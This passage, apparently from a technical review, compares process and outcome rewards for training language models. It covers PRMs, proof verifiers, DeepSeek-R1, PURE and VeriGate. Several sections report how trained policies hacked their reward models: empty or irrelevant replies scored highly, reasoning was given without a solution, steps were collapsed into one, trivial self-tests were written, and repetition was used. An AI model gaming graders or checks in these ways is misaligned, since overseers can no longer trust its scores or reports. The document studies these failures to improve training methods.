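Uesato and colleagues expected process-based feedback to favour steps that people understand, but an AI judge might approve a step that no person can follow. AI feedback can therefore qualify as process supervision without providing one of the benefits people wanted from it.

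It is also hard to know what an AI judge was trained on. Fan and colleagues, for example, don't know Jev's training data. If Jev's developers trained it on records of which agents succeeded, its judgments of progress depend partly on results, even when it judges a step without seeing how the run ends. Many current language models learned partly from rewards for correct final answers, so this concern applies widely.

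Learning from outcomes can't by itself disqualify a judge, because people learn from results too. An engineer who distrusts a certain kind of bolt has probably seen one fail. If process supervision required judges whose standards were not shaped at all by past successes and failures, nobody could provide it. The supervisor in the 2020 decoupled-approval experiment had also learned from true rewards, and the experiment's designers still considered the method process-based.

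A more workable test is whether the policy can raise its score by changing its results. It cannot if the judge is fixed and sees nothing after the step. Such a judge's scoring may still be flawed. It may give trivial software tests high scores, for instance, because programs with trivial tests usually passed in its training data. The policy can exploit that flaw, but it gains nothing by tampering with later measurements. If developers keep retraining the judge on the policy's own successes, however, results can affect scores again, because a successful hack in one round trains the judge to give similar hacks high scores in the next.

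By this test, a fixed Monte Carlo reward model looks better than one might expect, because it scores a step without seeing how that run ends. But it has learned to predict the same measure that the policy might hack. If the model that completed the solutions often finished a hack that had already started, the reward model will give the first half of that hack a high score. Farquhar and colleagues saw something close to this in their loan experiment, where a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, so they seem right to refuse to use Monte Carlo labels.

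A judge's training also doesn't determine what it ends up judging. In the 2022 mathematics experiment, the ORM was trained on outcomes but came to track the correctness of steps.

### One score for a whole proof

Most of the systems so far combine two things: a judge that looks at the work in progress and rewards that arrive often. Proof graders separate them. Many proofs have no final answer that a program could check, so someone has to read the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model called a verifier to read an entire proof, describe any problems and give it a single score:

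- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous.
- 0.5 if the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or omissions.
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a severe gap.

A second model writes the proofs and gets this score as its reward. However many lines a proof contains, the verifier returns one number.

Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's. A verifier could therefore get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. In the last two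 rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proofs, and 24% of its reward depended on this assessment. A worthless proof could receive a reward of up to 0.24 if the model rated it 0, but nothing if the model rated it 1. Using a lot of computing power, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

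Shao and colleagues therefore got strong results by judging reasoning without rewarding each step. The rule in the household experiment constantly rewarded steps regardless of whether they were useful, and the agent did worse than it did with no step rewards.

A grader can also read the reasoning without scoring it. *$V_1$* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI grader that reads a complete solution and rates it from 1 to 10 "based solely on the final answer". The grader may use the reasoning only to decide whether to trust the answer. This grader and the verifier of Shao and colleagues both read the same text and return one number, but the grader should give the faulty pens solution a 10, because the answer is right, while the verifier should give it a 0.

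A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares AI graders' explanations with those of experts, including where each locates the error. When a rejection counted only if the explanation was correct, the share of flawed proofs the graders caught fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caught 55.8% of the flawed proofs. Two others recognised more than 95% of valid proofs but caught only about a third of the flawed ones.

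In 2023, OpenAI used a judge that checked every step but returned one verdict per solution, and called this outcome supervision. MONA's conditions suggest that it is process supervision. If the whole proof counts as one action, no reward comes back from later steps, and the score doesn't depend on the proof's effects in the world. But treating a long proof as one action is reasonable only if the grader can judge it reliably, and the *AdvancedMathBench* results suggest that many graders can't.

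### How each definition classifies these systems

The last three columns of the table give the verdicts of the first three views. "Independent of results" requires both myopic training and a judge that doesn't rely on the policy's results. The fourth view has no column of its own because the definition Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use gives the same verdicts as "Intermediate states".

| Feedback | Judge | Does the judge see the result? | Do later rewards flow back? | Correct steps | Intermediate states | Independent of results |
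|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with human labels | People | They know the right answer | Not in the 2022 experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training is myopic |
| Monte Carlo labels | A program that checks answers | The score is a success rate | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| Motif-style rewards | AI | Only the immediate result | Yes | No | Yes | No, because training is not myopic |
| Judge used by Fan and colleagues | AI | Yes | Yes, through GRPO's term | No, it judges progress | Yes | No |
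| Whole-proof grader | AI | It sees the whole proof | There are none | Yes for the judgement, no for the label | No | Yes, if the proof is one step |
| MONA's approval | People or AI | No | No | Only if the overseer judges correctness | Yes | Yes |

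## Which rewards train better models, and how models exploit them

A reward model can choose among answers that a policy has already written, or it can supply the reward that the policy trains on. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose, and many newer PRMs have a similar role. For example, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM to find the weakest step of a solution, and the model then rewrites the solution from that step on.

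Training is a harder test of a reward model than ranking is, because the policy changes in response to the scores. If a PRM overrates a rare kind of bad answer, it does little harm when ranking a few dozen candidates, since such an answer may not be among them. But a policy trained against the same PRM can learn to write that kind of answer every time.

### DeepSeek's case against step rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model with a report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that contains a much-cited argument for outcome rewards. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was between the required tags, but it did not assess the reasoning's content. To check the answers, a program compared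 math answers with stored ones and ran code on test cases.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions also grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although neither behavior was directly rewarded.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs as well, and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
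- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A policy that trains against a learned PRM will end up hacking it. Retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but found their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no figures in its discussion of PRMs, and cautions that its failures with them don't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek was also worried about reward hacking with learned outcome reward models, so it avoided them for reasoning tasks. Its main distinction was therefore between a rule that checks answers and a neural network that scores them.

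A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) explains that a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward, because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. DeepSeek makes this point about the value functions that some training algorithms need, but it applies to Monte Carlo step labels too. Revision is also a problem for correctness labels, because a rule that counts every step after the first mistake as wrong would penalise the self-correction that R1-Zero learned.

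No program can check answers to writing tasks and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek used rewards learned from preferences. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times in random order, kept the pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model on 66,000 of them. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

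The helpfulness scores covered only the final summary of each response, so that they would interfere less with the reasoning. Rewarding visible reasoning can make it a less faithful record of how a model reached its answer, because training favours reasoning that looks good to the judge.

*DeepSeek-R1* is almost two years old, so it doesn't establish what leading laboratories do now. DeepSeek itself later used a learned verifier to train its proof-writing model.

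### Sums and minimums

In April 2025, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that much of the hacking comes from the way training combines step scores. When researchers use a PRM to rank finished answers, they often judge each answer by its worst step. In reinforcement learning, however, a step normally gets credit for the sum of its own score and all later ones. The researchers' method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If r_t is the PRM's score for step t of n, and w is the worst step, the two kinds of credit are

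Sum: G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n

Minimum: G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

When a solution's reward is the minimum of its step rewards, adding more good steps earns nothing. The steps leading up to the worst one are penalized along with it, and the steps after it are neither rewarded nor penalized.

The table shows the results of applying both formulas to a faulty solution from the researchers' training runs. The model reasons about the problem in the first three steps and tries to solve it in the other six.

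| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The PRM correctly gave the incorrect steps negative scores here. But when credit is the sum of the step scores, the thinking steps still get a lot of credit and every step of the actual solution gets a penalty, so the policy learns to think about problems without solving them. When credit is the minimum score instead, the whole path to the worst step becomes less likely.

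In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score by a weight

exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

and then adds up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the lowest scores get almost all the weight.

Summing step rewards causes a problem similar to the waiting problem in the key-and-door task. Potential-based shaping solves the waiting problem but also cancels out the judge's low scores for individual steps. PURE uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum, so a low score on a single step lowers the value of the whole solution.

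Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. They then trained three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 8,000 competition problems. They rewarded one version of each model using the PRM's step scores alone, one using answer checks alone, and one using step scores plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

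| Model | Before training | Step scores | Checked answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores and checked answers did about equally well. (The five results behind the reported average of 49.3 average 48.3, so that row probably contains a misprint.) Combining step scores with checked answers worked best for all three models. Nearly all of the largest gain, from 48.3 to 53.3, comes from a single benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Step scores also made training faster. On one benchmark, both versions that used them matched the accuracy of checked answers alone in about 30% as many training steps.

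Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, even when it included some checked answers. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30, well below its score before training.

The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the policy trained on step scores alone, its PRM scores kept rising after training step 270 while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The table reports each model's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show this decline. Without an answer key, it would be hard to know when to stop training.

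### What the policies learned to write

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies exploited the PRM:

- **Thinking without solving.** The policy wrote the kind of steps that had earned the most credit under the sum and left out the solution.
- **One enormous step.** In one variant, training subtracted the average score per step of the other attempts from each step's score. This penalised solutions with many steps, so the policy put everything into a single step, and the PRM could no longer check the work piece by piece.
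- **No steps at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, so it gave these responses high scores.

A judge that checks only correctness won't penalize the empty response, because a solution with no steps contains no mistakes. The policy also needs a reward for finishing. The shopping agent that browsed instead of buying had a similar problem, although its judge measured progress.

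The researchers think hacks like the empty response are inevitable with a PRM of this design unless training also includes some checked answers. A judge that writes out an assessment might also help, but they did not test one.

Checking answers with a program did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step rewards, a few long and highly repetitive responses still ended in the right answer, and the program marked them correct because it checked only the answer. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then gave such responses no reward, but the policy began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

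### Step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use step scores only where checked answers provide no signal. GRPO, which DeepSeek also used, learns nothing from the results if all the attempts at a problem get the same reward. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A model with a 5% success rate on a problem has a 66% chance of failing all eight of its attempts. Small models often fail every attempt at a problem. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt at 45.6% of MATH problems, and after one pass through the training data it still failed every attempt at 39.9%.

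VeriGate works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
3. If all are right, the PRM stays off too, because the policy can already solve the problem.
4. If all are wrong, the PRM scores every step. Each step gets credit for the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus the average for that problem and divided by the standard deviation.

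The next table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers, ordinary GRPO | 24.8 |
| Checked answers, refined version of GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, always on | 10.0 |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| Separate step scores, always on | 21.7 |
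| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The gate seems to matter more than how the PRM's scores are combined. It raises even the crude product from 10.0 to 26.7, and without it both kinds of step reward do worse than checked answers alone. VeriGate's advantage is modest. The plain average rose by 3.0 points, and by 1.6 points for a larger model. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20%, which is an average of relative gains and comes mostly from one benchmark's jump from 15.1 to 27.7. VeriGate leads the refined version of GRPO, which uses no step scores, by only 1.2 points.

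Step scores made a bigger difference when success was very rare. The researchers collected 2,969 MATH problems that the small model failed on every attempt after one round of GRPO, and trained only on those. Average accuracy was 14.9 with ordinary GRPO, 23.4 with the product of step scores and 24.7 with VeriGate. Even crude step scores were much better than a check that the policy almost never passed. But ordinary GRPO on the full set of problems did just as well as VeriGate on the hard ones, which suggests that adding easier problems also works well.

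The policy trained on the product also learned to exploit the PRM. On hard problems, its solutions scored 0.51 on average with the PRM used in training but 0.03 with a different PRM. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14. The hacked solutions tended to be longer, with more steps and certain recurring words. In one example, the policy worked through a geometry problem in neat, plausible steps and got the wrong answer. VeriGate's higher score from the second PRM is encouraging, but it did not lead to more correct answers, as both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems.

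Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all of the PRM's summed scores for a problem, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect VeriGate. The proof doesn't cover a more natural case, in which a certain style of writing raises the score of every step by 0.1. The summed credit then rises by 0.5 for a step with four steps after it, but by only 0.1 for the last step. Early steps in long solutions gain the most, which is the same bias Cheng and colleagues found. The gate limits the damage, because the PRM has no influence on a problem when some of the attempts succeed.

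### Step rewards without a learned judge

In these experiments, step rewards could do badly simply because the PRM makes mistakes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* avoids this by using a program to compare each calculation in a solution with the worked solution in GSM8K. The step reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for solutions that are more than 1.5 times as long as the worked one. The policy, a small model with half a billion parameters, trains on

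R = λ · R_process + (1 − λ) · R_outcome

where λ is the weight on the step reward. Besides the large gap between step rewards alone and outcome rewards alone, the study reports results for three mixtures:

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% |

The step reward uses a complete solution written by a person, while the outcome reward uses only the answer, so this is weaker evidence for rewarding steps than it looks. The last calculation in a worked solution usually produces the answer, so the step reward partly covers the result too. The policy receives the step reward as one number for the whole solution, so the improvement can't come from telling it which step was wrong. Partial credit is a more likely explanation. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the dip at 0.1 may be chance.

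Higher accuracy did not mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically well-formed in 56% of solutions before training, 40% after training on outcomes alone, 22% after training on steps alone, and 60% after training on the mixture with λ = 0.9. According to the abstract, step rewards produced more valid reasoning, but these figures support that only for the mixture. The policy trained on steps alone also wrote much longer solutions than the worked ones, sometimes repeating steps or digressing and then returning. Such a policy can match the expected calculations without producing a sound argument.

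### Step scores that decide where to sample

Comparisons on long agent tasks are rare. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, provide one for software repair, where an agent has up to 50 turns to read code, edit it and run tests. They use step scores only to decide which unfinished attempts deserve more exploration:

1. The agent starts four attempts at a problem.
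2. After every 13 turns, a scorer rates each unfinished attempt from 0 to 1.
3. The two best attempts each split into two continuations. An attempt stops early if its score is more than 0.5 below the median, or if the agent repeats the same action six times.
4. GRPO then trains on all the attempts, including the stopped ones, using only the reward for the final result.

The researchers tested a model with 4 billion parameters on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

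| How training attempts branch | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No branching, ordinary GRPO | 22.2% |
| Random branching | 24.8% |
| Branching where the model is uncertain | 25.4% |
| Branching guided by a language-model judge | 26.0% |
| Branching guided by a PRM | 27.2% |

Random branching alone adds 2.6 points, about half of the 5-point gain. The PRM's guidance adds another 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500. Each agent tried each problem only once, so that difference could be due to chance. Changing how often or how widely attempts branched lowered the result to between 22.0% and 26.6%.

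Under this design, the policy gains little from exploiting the scorer's errors, because an attempt that the scorer overrates gets more continuations but earns a reward only if the final result is good. Early stopping is a partial exception. Stopped attempts serve as negative examples, so a low score can act as a penalty. Li and colleagues also warn that their PRM may favour actions with longer responses.

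Fan, Zheng and colleagues saw much larger gains when they added a judge's step scores directly to the reward for household tasks. In robotics, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* reports that training was about twice as fast with a step reward learned from successful and unsuccessful runs. In many cases the robots learned tasks they could not learn from the final result alone. The paper also proves that any policy that maximises the step reward maximises the original outcome reward.

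### Reliable, rare and missing checks

When a program can check the result reliably and the policy sometimes succeeds, outcome rewards are hard to beat. R1-Zero learned from only an outcome reward and a format reward. Adding step scores to the outcome reward can speed up training and may raise accuracy by a few points, but replacing the program's check with step scores gives the policy something new to exploit.

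Step scores help most when a reliable check exists but the policy rarely passes it. This is true of the hard problems in VeriGate, the robot tasks and the deeper levels of NetHack. Even a few checked results are worth keeping. In PURE, having answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable and give the best accuracy.

When answers can't be checked, a learned score may be the only option, and it is safest to use it briefly. DeepSeek limited its preference-derived rewards to 400 training steps, and PURE's policy began hacking its PRM after 270. The models and training methods were very different, so these numbers are not a general rule. The danger seems to come from optimising any learned score for too long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes process rewards as easier to hack if they are badly specified, but DeepSeek worried about hacking even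 though its preference-derived rewards scored finished responses.

A check is unreliable if the policy can influence it. In the MONA experiments, a model learned through ordinary training to write trivial tests for its own code, and Motif's agent passed the Oracle check by hallucinating.

### Bad scores and bad uses of good scores

Some of the failures happen because the reward model is inaccurate. A more accurate judge, for example, would have given low scores to the neat but wrong geometry. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched the correctness of final answers reasonably well on MATH problems but poorly on a harder set, where many correct solutions got low scores.

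Better labels should help with this. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used a program that finds the shortest plan to compute exact labels for about a million steps in puzzles and transport problems. They note that PRM800K's annotators only had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of its labels could be wrong. Adding the exact labels to existing training data improved PRMs in mathematics and other reasoning. Pisano and Navigli tested how well the PRMs judge reasoning, but did not test what policies learn from them.

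Even correct step labels can reward bad behavior if they are combined badly. Pisano and Navigli give 1 to an action on a shortest plan, 0.75 to a harmless detour, 0.5 to an action that the agent will have to undo, 0.25 to one that makes the goal unreachable and 0 to an illegal one. If an agent were rewarded with the sum of these scores, a perfect three-step plan would earn 3, while ten detours would earn 7.5. PURE provides the clearest experimental evidence of this problem. It changed only how the scores were combined, keeping the same PRM and problems. Training collapsed at step 25 with the sum but worked until step 270 with the minimum.

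In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give a general condition for step rewards to lead to the right behaviour. At every point in a run, any action that is best for the total step reward must also be best for the final outcome. They study agents that can buy clues before guessing a hidden answer. A correct guess after clues with a total cost of C earns δ^C, where δ is below 1, so each clue reduces the reward for a correct guess.

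Suppose each clue multiplies the reward for a correct answer by δ = 0.9, and an agent is 70% sure of the answer. If a clue would make it 95% sure, taking it raises the expected reward from 0.70 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If a second clue would make it 99% sure, taking it would lower the expected reward to 0.81 × 0.99 = 0.80, so the agent should stop and guess. A step reward for each increase in confidence would still give the agent 0.04 for the second clue, encouraging it to continue even though its confidence is measured perfectly. When Wu and colleagues trained models in this setting, different rewards led to different decisions, and bringing the step reward closer to the condition for taking another clue changed the decisions accordingly.

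Most comparisons of step and outcome rewards change several things at once. VeriGate's always-on step scores replaced an exact check with a learned score and also changed how credit was assigned to each step. The small GSM8K model got extra information along with its step rewards. In its discussion of PRMs, DeepSeek doesn't explain how it combined the step scores, so its disappointing results could have come from a poor PRM, from adding up the scores, or both.
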